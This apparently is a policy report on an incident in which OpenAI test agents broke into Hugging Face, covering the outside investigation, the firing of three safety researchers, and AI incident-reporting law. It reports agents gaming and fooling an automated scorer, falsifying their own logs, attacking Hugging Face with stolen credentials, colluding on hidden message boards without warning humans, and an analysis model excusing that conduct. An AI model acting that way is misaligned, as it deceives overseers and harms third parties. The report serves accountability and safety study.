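Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Still, the dates are damaging, though Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. An independent investigator would want to interview the staff who let the test continue on 27 June and find out who heard about the problem from the team that noticed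 it in May, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could do neither under their terms.

The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings from OpenAI's review, and OpenAI (2026) said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. But OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to help its lawyers, and the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for getting round obstacles in unauthorised ways. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination may well have been rare, but by OpenAI's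 own account training had reinforced the habits that made it dangerous. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

### Where the two accounts differ

The reports give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI presents it as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, within hours of making contact with one another. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

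A company that thinks its agents were stealing answers can hide the answers better. If the agents were trying to deceive a scorer, the company also has to worry about its other automated checks, including those that help it judge whether a model is safe. The investigators' explanation is better supported, because they quote the agents' reasoning and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the agents' instructions and the example messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The report quotes a short message from May, while the investigators' 91 pages include many more messages and describe the instructions, which told agents to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

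The two accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different records from those the investigators received. The investigators couldn't pursue the point because OpenAI's claims were outside the scope of their inquiry and they didn't see its report before publication, though OpenAI had read several drafts of theirs.

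The accounts agree that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. Some later coverage missed this distinction, including Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which describes the agents as hiding their behaviour from the company's human workers. The investigators found that of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a person, and found three to six that briefly considered it but none that did.

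### What two more visits changed

OpenAI's invitations to return greatly improved the inquiry. On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, but the full set of messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. They then offered OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader data and publishing sooner with a clear statement of the gaps. OpenAI chose to publish sooner, saying it would take too long to assemble the data.

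During their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. They could trace only a few of the messages about the attack, so their transcripts were probably missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of that activity. It then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

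The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified records, which one of their earlier searches for deception had missed. By then they could also reconstruct the large joint projects that had led to the attack. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its readers would not have known about either finding.

The first transcripts were genuine, but OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. That was a sensible way to study the break-in, but it could easily miss other things the agents were doing. Outside investigators who rely on a company's selection of evidence can therefore reach a misleading conclusion even if the company is honest. In this case, OpenAI helped to measure how much evidence was missing and then provided most of it.

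The investigators still call their answers preliminary. Some records were incomplete, and OpenAI's own investigation was continuing while they worked. They ran 12 automated searches of the full set of transcripts for things such as deception and attempts to delete messages, but had too little time to make much use of the results from three.

### An analyst from the same incident

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that took part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand but admit they often had to defer to the agents' judgement.

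The agents made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing this transcript didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case. It suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacking agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

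The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed a lie. It had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity during the incident, and the investigators worried that reading about this might encourage it to do the same again.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators could read quoted messages themselves and check their chronology against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. Estimates of how many agents did something are less certain, because they depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified long stretches of text. These include the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack and the 7% figure for falsified records, which the investigators think is probably too low.

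Using another company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but that model could still have made ordinary errors. OpenAI would also have had to let a rival's product read the reasoning of its unreleased model. A better solution might be for an assessor to run a model on its own secure computers, if it could find one capable enough.

### Narrow terms, early access

The main complaint about the inquiry is that OpenAI got credit for allowing an independent investigation whose terms excluded the company's own conduct. OpenAI chose the dates and the first batch of evidence, and it could redact the result. But the investigators agreed to the subjects, and six of the seven questions closely match ones METR had proposed earlier. Outsiders learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them in time.

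The investigators think the inquiry set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access nine days after it identified its agents as the likely attackers, while its staff were still working out what had happened. OpenAI's researchers answered their questions during a very busy period, and the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also allowed them to publish an explanation of the attack that differs from its own.

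That praise deserves slightly less weight because the investigators admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The precedent also depends on the goodwill of a company that has since dismissed its own contact with METR, in a dispute the next section covers.

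Both sides are partly right because they are judging different things. Early access gave the investigators evidence about the models that no outsider could otherwise have obtained, and much of it would have been harder to collect months later. But the inquiry's terms prevented it from holding OpenAI to account. Readers should be wary if a lab cites this kind of investigation as evidence that its safeguards or its response were sound.

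### What a full investigation would need

METR published a proposal for such inquiries just before this one began. It wants companies to keep systematic records of agent misbehaviour and to investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the company's remedies would address the cause. The table compares METR's proposal with the August inquiry.

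| What METR proposed | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
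| Remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the remedies would work | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

Removing training data and retraining a large model could be very expensive, so METR suggests it only for the most thorough investigations. Searching the training data should be easier. OpenAI has already reviewed millions of past runs for this kind of misbehaviour, and an outsider could begin by checking a sample of that work.

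METR's proposal would depend on the company's consent, as the August inquiry did, unless the law made it mandatory. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. As Common Dreams reports, they point out that the board can issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Under their proposal, the new body would investigate only incidents that meet clear criteria and could work with groups such as METR, and the law would protect some confidential information.

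An investigator with such powers could have chosen its own dates and demanded the records of the decision on 27 June. It could also have required OpenAI to find a safe way to run the main model, which the company has kept in restricted storage. But it might have started more slowly than METR did, and it would have to compete with the labs for experts. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also reveal internal records, but the court would decide whether the company broke the law, which may not require a full explanation of why the models misbehaved.

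Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face is an exception, because it had its own records of the attack. It published a detailed analysis in July, counting roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Its early announcement also helped OpenAI connect the attack to its own agents. The victim of an AI incident won't always notice the attack or have the skill to analyse it, and an incident that stays inside a lab may have no outside victim.

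Any investigator also has to know that there is something to investigate. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the connection. In a separate case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI learned of the problem in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks. OpenAI may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened, but the dates alone don't show how much.

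## Can employees report what a lab leaves out?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

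Employees may know that their company has left a danger out of its public account. Outside assessors depend on such people, because an assessor can't request a record without some idea that it exists. For example, OpenAI researchers told the Hugging Face investigators about the agents' earlier message boards. But staff take a risk when they talk to outsiders, and a dispute at OpenAI has drawn attention to that risk.

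### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't monitor. Wang had campaigned for slower AI development.

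The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", but the company began looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. Some of them had set their messages to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

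OpenAI said on 9 October that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its decision to fire them had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. In the same statement, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it also mentioned a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. OpenAI later said they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information they mishandled.

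The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it thinks she did wrong.

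| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they leak secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to outsiders | Very little, because neither side has published the messages and some may no longer exist |
| Did they have permission for their outside contacts? | It had not approved the use of Signal | Korbak's job required contact with METR, and Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt | OpenAI did assign Korbak to work with METR; the other permissions are unverified |
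| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke its rules | They put safety ahead of the company's interests | The researchers say they have no written reasons, and OpenAI has published no evidence |

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent. All three had publicly criticised the company or the industry while they worked at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI may have minded public criticism less than close contact with outside investigators. Korbak had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while the head of research and safety wanted to keep METR from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

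Privacy is a reasonable excuse for OpenAI not to discuss former employees in public, but it doesn't explain why the company would refuse to give the three employees written reasons, if their account is right. It is also possible that OpenAI found a real breach of its rules and punished it more harshly because the three had become inconvenient. Nobody outside the company has the evidence to decide which explanation is correct.

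### What the researchers asked for

In their letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to embed outside assessors as it had promised, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. They also wanted written rules on contact with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

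OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI would have said this even if it didn't mean it, so its later conduct is more informative. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo's agreement also makes one boundary clear, but it requires that OpenAI know before staff outside an approved list talk to the assessors, which gives staff less freedom than the letter asked for.

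The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked it to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Outsiders can't check Korbak's private conversations, and both researchers have an interest in the dispute. But whoever is right, employees could become more cautious because they have seen three colleagues lose their jobs for reasons that nobody has explained in detail.

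### The case for secrecy

OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. Around the time of the dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A lab can't let each employee decide which model designs are safe to share, because one mistake could give a rival years of work. If Astra's technique did make reasoning harder to read, publishing the details could also harm safety by helping other companies build models that are just as hard to monitor.

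A company can also reasonably require employees to use approved channels. Disappearing messages protect conversations from thieves, and Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also destroy records that an investigator might later need. In this case, the missing messages could have helped either side.

These arguments justify rules about what staff may discuss and through which channels, provided that staff know the rules beforehand. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, for instance, an employee who passed on a secret model design would break a stated rule, but one who described a monitoring failure would not.

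### The 2024 agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after journalists revealed the terms.

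Such agreements make an omission harder to notice, because the public can't tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who has signed away the right to make them. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

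The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, support open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It said that if those processes failed, employees should be able to go public without retaliation, while protecting trade secrets as far as possible. The request for an independent organisation anticipated the problem that the three researchers would face two years later.

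### Hotlines, directors, officials and reporters

Employees can usually report a concern most easily inside the company. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. Staff can generally describe confidential matters on such a line because the information stays within the company. But they need to know who reads the reports, because a hotline offers little help if they go to the executive whose decision is the problem. Senators asked OpenAI that year who its whistleblower channels reported to, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz.

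Directors can overrule that executive and read confidential material, but employees may still be penalized for approaching them. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that when he was an OpenAI researcher, human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about poor security with the board after a major incident (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

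A government official can investigate and punish a lab. US trade-secret law also protects a person who gives a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. California's attorney general, who can receive reports from AI lab employees, is suing OpenAI. His office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). What employees told executives before the July attack could be important evidence of what the company knew.

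Reporters can make a concern public quickly, as The New York Times did with the two employees' warnings. But US law gives private-sector employees little protection if they give a journalist confidential information covered by their contract. Anonymity protects employees only while the company can't identify them, and OpenAI's investigation started with a news story.

### Three sets of legal protection

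Employees' protection depends on their job, the kind of danger and the person they tell. California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, but it would need to pass both chambers to become law.

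| | SB 53 (in force) | EU rules (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which concerns count? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, serious security weaknesses, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
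| Who may receive the report? | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with suitable authority | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Federal officials, Congress, or people inside the company who can act |

SB 53 covers dangers that break no law, but only if they are catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. An employee who had warned the attorney general before the attack would have had to show that the same weaknesses could cause much greater harm.

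Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A product engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not be protected, because managing such dangers isn't part of the job. The contractors who talked with Anthropic's models while its bioweapon filters weren't running would also fall outside the law. The federal bill would cover independent contractors, which is a considerable improvement.

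For employees who do qualify, SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send the reporting employee monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Under the law, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

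The federal bill has supporters in both parties. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that many of them have promised to investigate technology companies. They have not yet settled how Congress will handle AI.

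### Telling an assessor instead of a regulator

Suppose a safety researcher at a California lab learns that the lab's monitoring misses a large share of the work its AI agents do internally. She thinks an agent could use the gap to cause a catastrophe. The lab has never claimed that its monitoring was complete, so it has broken no law. She tells an outside assessor rather than a regulator. The assessor is already studying the lab's safeguards and would know what to ask next.

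SB 53 probably covers her job and may cover the danger, but it doesn't protect a report to a private assessor, who is neither a public authority nor someone inside the company with power to investigate. The federal bill, as Grassley introduced it, defines a violation broadly enough to include a failure to respond to the danger, but it too would protect her only if she told an official, Congress or a suitable person at the lab. The trade-secret exception doesn't help either, since she isn't reporting a suspected crime or other violation to an official or a lawyer.

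If she worked in Paris, the monitoring gap might breach the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. EU law would then protect her if she reported it to the company or to an authority. It would still not normally protect her for telling an assessor privately, and it protects public disclosure only in cases such as an imminent danger or an authority's failure to act.

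The same distinction could matter in a lawsuit over the October dismissals. SB 53 might help the researchers if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warning executives or directors about a catastrophic danger. If OpenAI dismissed them for talking to METR or Greenblatt, the law probably wouldn't protect them, even if everything they said was true and none of it was secret.

Legislators could close this gap by adding qualified assessors to the list of people who may receive a report. They could require those assessors to keep the information confidential, and protect employees only for disclosing what is needed to explain the danger. That would cover a description of unmonitored agents but not a copy of the model's design. Labs could give their staff written permission on the same terms without waiting for such a law. Anthropic has already partly done this for METR, but an employee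 who relied on that permission would still be trusting the company to honour it.

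## What must labs report by law, and who enforces it?

Until recently, a lab that broke its own safety framework usually faced nothing worse than criticism. California and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to document how they manage serious risks, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Each law lets authorities seek fines from labs that don't comply, but the labs still write most of the detailed rules themselves.

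### Rules that the company writes and the state enforces

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, described this approach in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and called it "enforced self-regulation". They wanted an alternative both to leaving companies alone and to imposing the same detailed rules on all of them. In their version, the government tells each company to write rules that suit its own business, and officials send the draft back if it is too weak. Once officials approve the rules, the company's own inspectors check that staff follow them, and government inspectors check on the company's inspectors. The state can punish the company for breaking these rules.

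This approach is attractive for AI because people who understand the work write the rules and can revise them faster than a legislature could. In-house inspectors also see far more than a visiting official would. But Ayres and Braithwaite knew that companies would try to write rules that suited them and that in-house inspectors might give in to management. They proposed requiring the head of compliance to tell the regulator whenever managers overruled the compliance staff. California's law has no such rule. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and under a rule like this the state would hear about each safety recommendation the leadership rejected.

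California's law, SB 53, also lets a large lab adopt a safety framework without official approval. The lab must publish the framework and follow it, so a strict promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose one lab promises to shut down its AI agents within an hour if monitoring fails, and another promises to respond "appropriately". If both take two hours, the first lab has broken the law. The state would struggle to prove that the second had broken it, even if that lab took a week.

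Labs can reduce this risk by keeping their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The separation also has an innocent explanation, since a legal document needs stable wording and a lab may want to revise its own policy often.

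The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The new laws may have contributed, but competition had already given the labs a strong reason to drop those promises.

At a minimum, SB 53 requires a lab's framework to cover capability thresholds, security, incident response and the risks of internal deployment, among other subjects. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a lab's models or how the lab manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban covers voluntary policies and blog posts as well as the framework. A lab that makes modest commitments in its framework therefore takes a risk if it describes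 its safety work in more impressive terms elsewhere.

### What the three laws require

The table summarises the main duties. The EU column combines the AI Act, which is binding, with its Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full set of duties? | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Broadly the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, that they offer in the EU |
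| What must they publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework, and reports on new models | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to officials? | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Incident reports and registration details | Under the Code, the full framework, model reports and incident reports |
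| How quickly must they report incidents? | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who judges whether the safeguards are adequate? | No official has to approve them | No official has to approve them, though a new state office oversees the labs | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
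| How can officials get evidence? | The attorney general's general power to issue subpoenas | The attorney general's general investigative powers | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

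New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which would have banned a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and it is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs.

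The EU's approach is closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's, because the AI Act imposes a duty that labs can't set for themselves. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, and the Commission can decide that a lab's measures fall short even if the lab fully followed its own framework. In serious cases, the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code of Practice when it came out in 2025, and Meta refused. A lab that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

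EU officials get more information than their counterparts in California, but the European public may get less. A lab that signs the Code sends its full safety documents to the AI Office and can limit publication to summaries. In California anyone can read a lab's framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and compare it with what the lab does. This helps journalists and outside researchers, but the attorney general can't sue a lab just because its framework is weak.

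The EU's fines are also much larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe 3% of it, or €600 million. A $1 million fine under California's SB 53 is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties under the law, and a far smaller share for the leading labs. California can seek a penalty for each violation, so the total could grow, but a lab might still find it cheaper to pay than to delay an important model by a month.

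### Would a lab have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face?

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack by its agents in July 2026. The attack was serious but apparently injured nobody, and the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED says the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

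Under SB 53, a lab must also report a model that deceives the lab in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law makes an exception for tests meant to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception may not apply. But outside investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this was not an attempt to subvert its controls.

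The EU's Code gives a lab five days to make its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and lists cyberattacks as an example of such a breach. One of the OpenAI models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The main one was an unreleased prototype, and it is less clear how rules for models on the EU market apply to it. If the deadline did apply, OpenAI probably met it, because it identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and told the public the next day.

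None of these deadlines would clearly have alerted officials to the earlier warning signs, such as the agents that reached the internet without permission in May. Aviation has a confidential reporting system to collect such near misses. SB 53 requires large labs to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but a lab could describe its overall assessment without listing every escape.

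The public also doesn't see the incident reports that labs file. California's open-records law doesn't cover them, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2027. In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and noted that the others could have had escapes they didn't disclose. Meta has since said its AI systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

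Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still thinks the law is strong but doesn't consider the work finished. He had to write a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom would sign, since Newsom had vetoed his tougher one in 2024. That explains the law's narrow definition of an incident but doesn't justify it. Legislators could lower the threshold for confidential reports to the state without making labs announce every failed test to the public.

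### Who has used these powers?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask a lab for documents and information, and fine the lab for an incomplete or misleading answer even if the model complies. The Commission doesn't have to announce these requests, so outsiders may not know which labs have received one. Labs have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

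In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI labs including OpenAI and Anthropic. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted that state and federal inquiries were increasing just as companies began to adopt the White House's self-regulatory accord.

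The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can get an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order. This could make a lab's safety promise a legal duty without a new AI law. An inquiry isn't an accusation, and the FTC may take no action after one.

In February, a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous wording in the Preparedness Framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

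The group may have been wrong about what the framework required. Still, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then explained what it meant, which is a problem with letting companies write their own rules. In Ayres and Braithwaite's version, an official could have asked for clearer wording before approving the framework. Private groups can't take such a dispute to court under SB 53, since only California's attorney general can sue for its penalties.

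The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been preparing for cases about AI. In November 2025 his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year later he sued a frontier lab over the safety of its testing, under much older laws.

### California's case against OpenAI

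In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. The office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November he sued both the company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

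The state brings two claims, one of them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state also says OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

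The other claim is public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state says unsafe tests endanger companies, public bodies and anyone who uses the internet, and that this danger outweighs any benefit the tests bring to society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

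The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance, and neither claim seeks a penalty under SB 53. The state asks for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. SB 53 could still come up, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful. But the older laws fit the facts more easily, because the state doesn't have to show that anyone died, that the danger was catastrophic, or that OpenAI broke its published framework.

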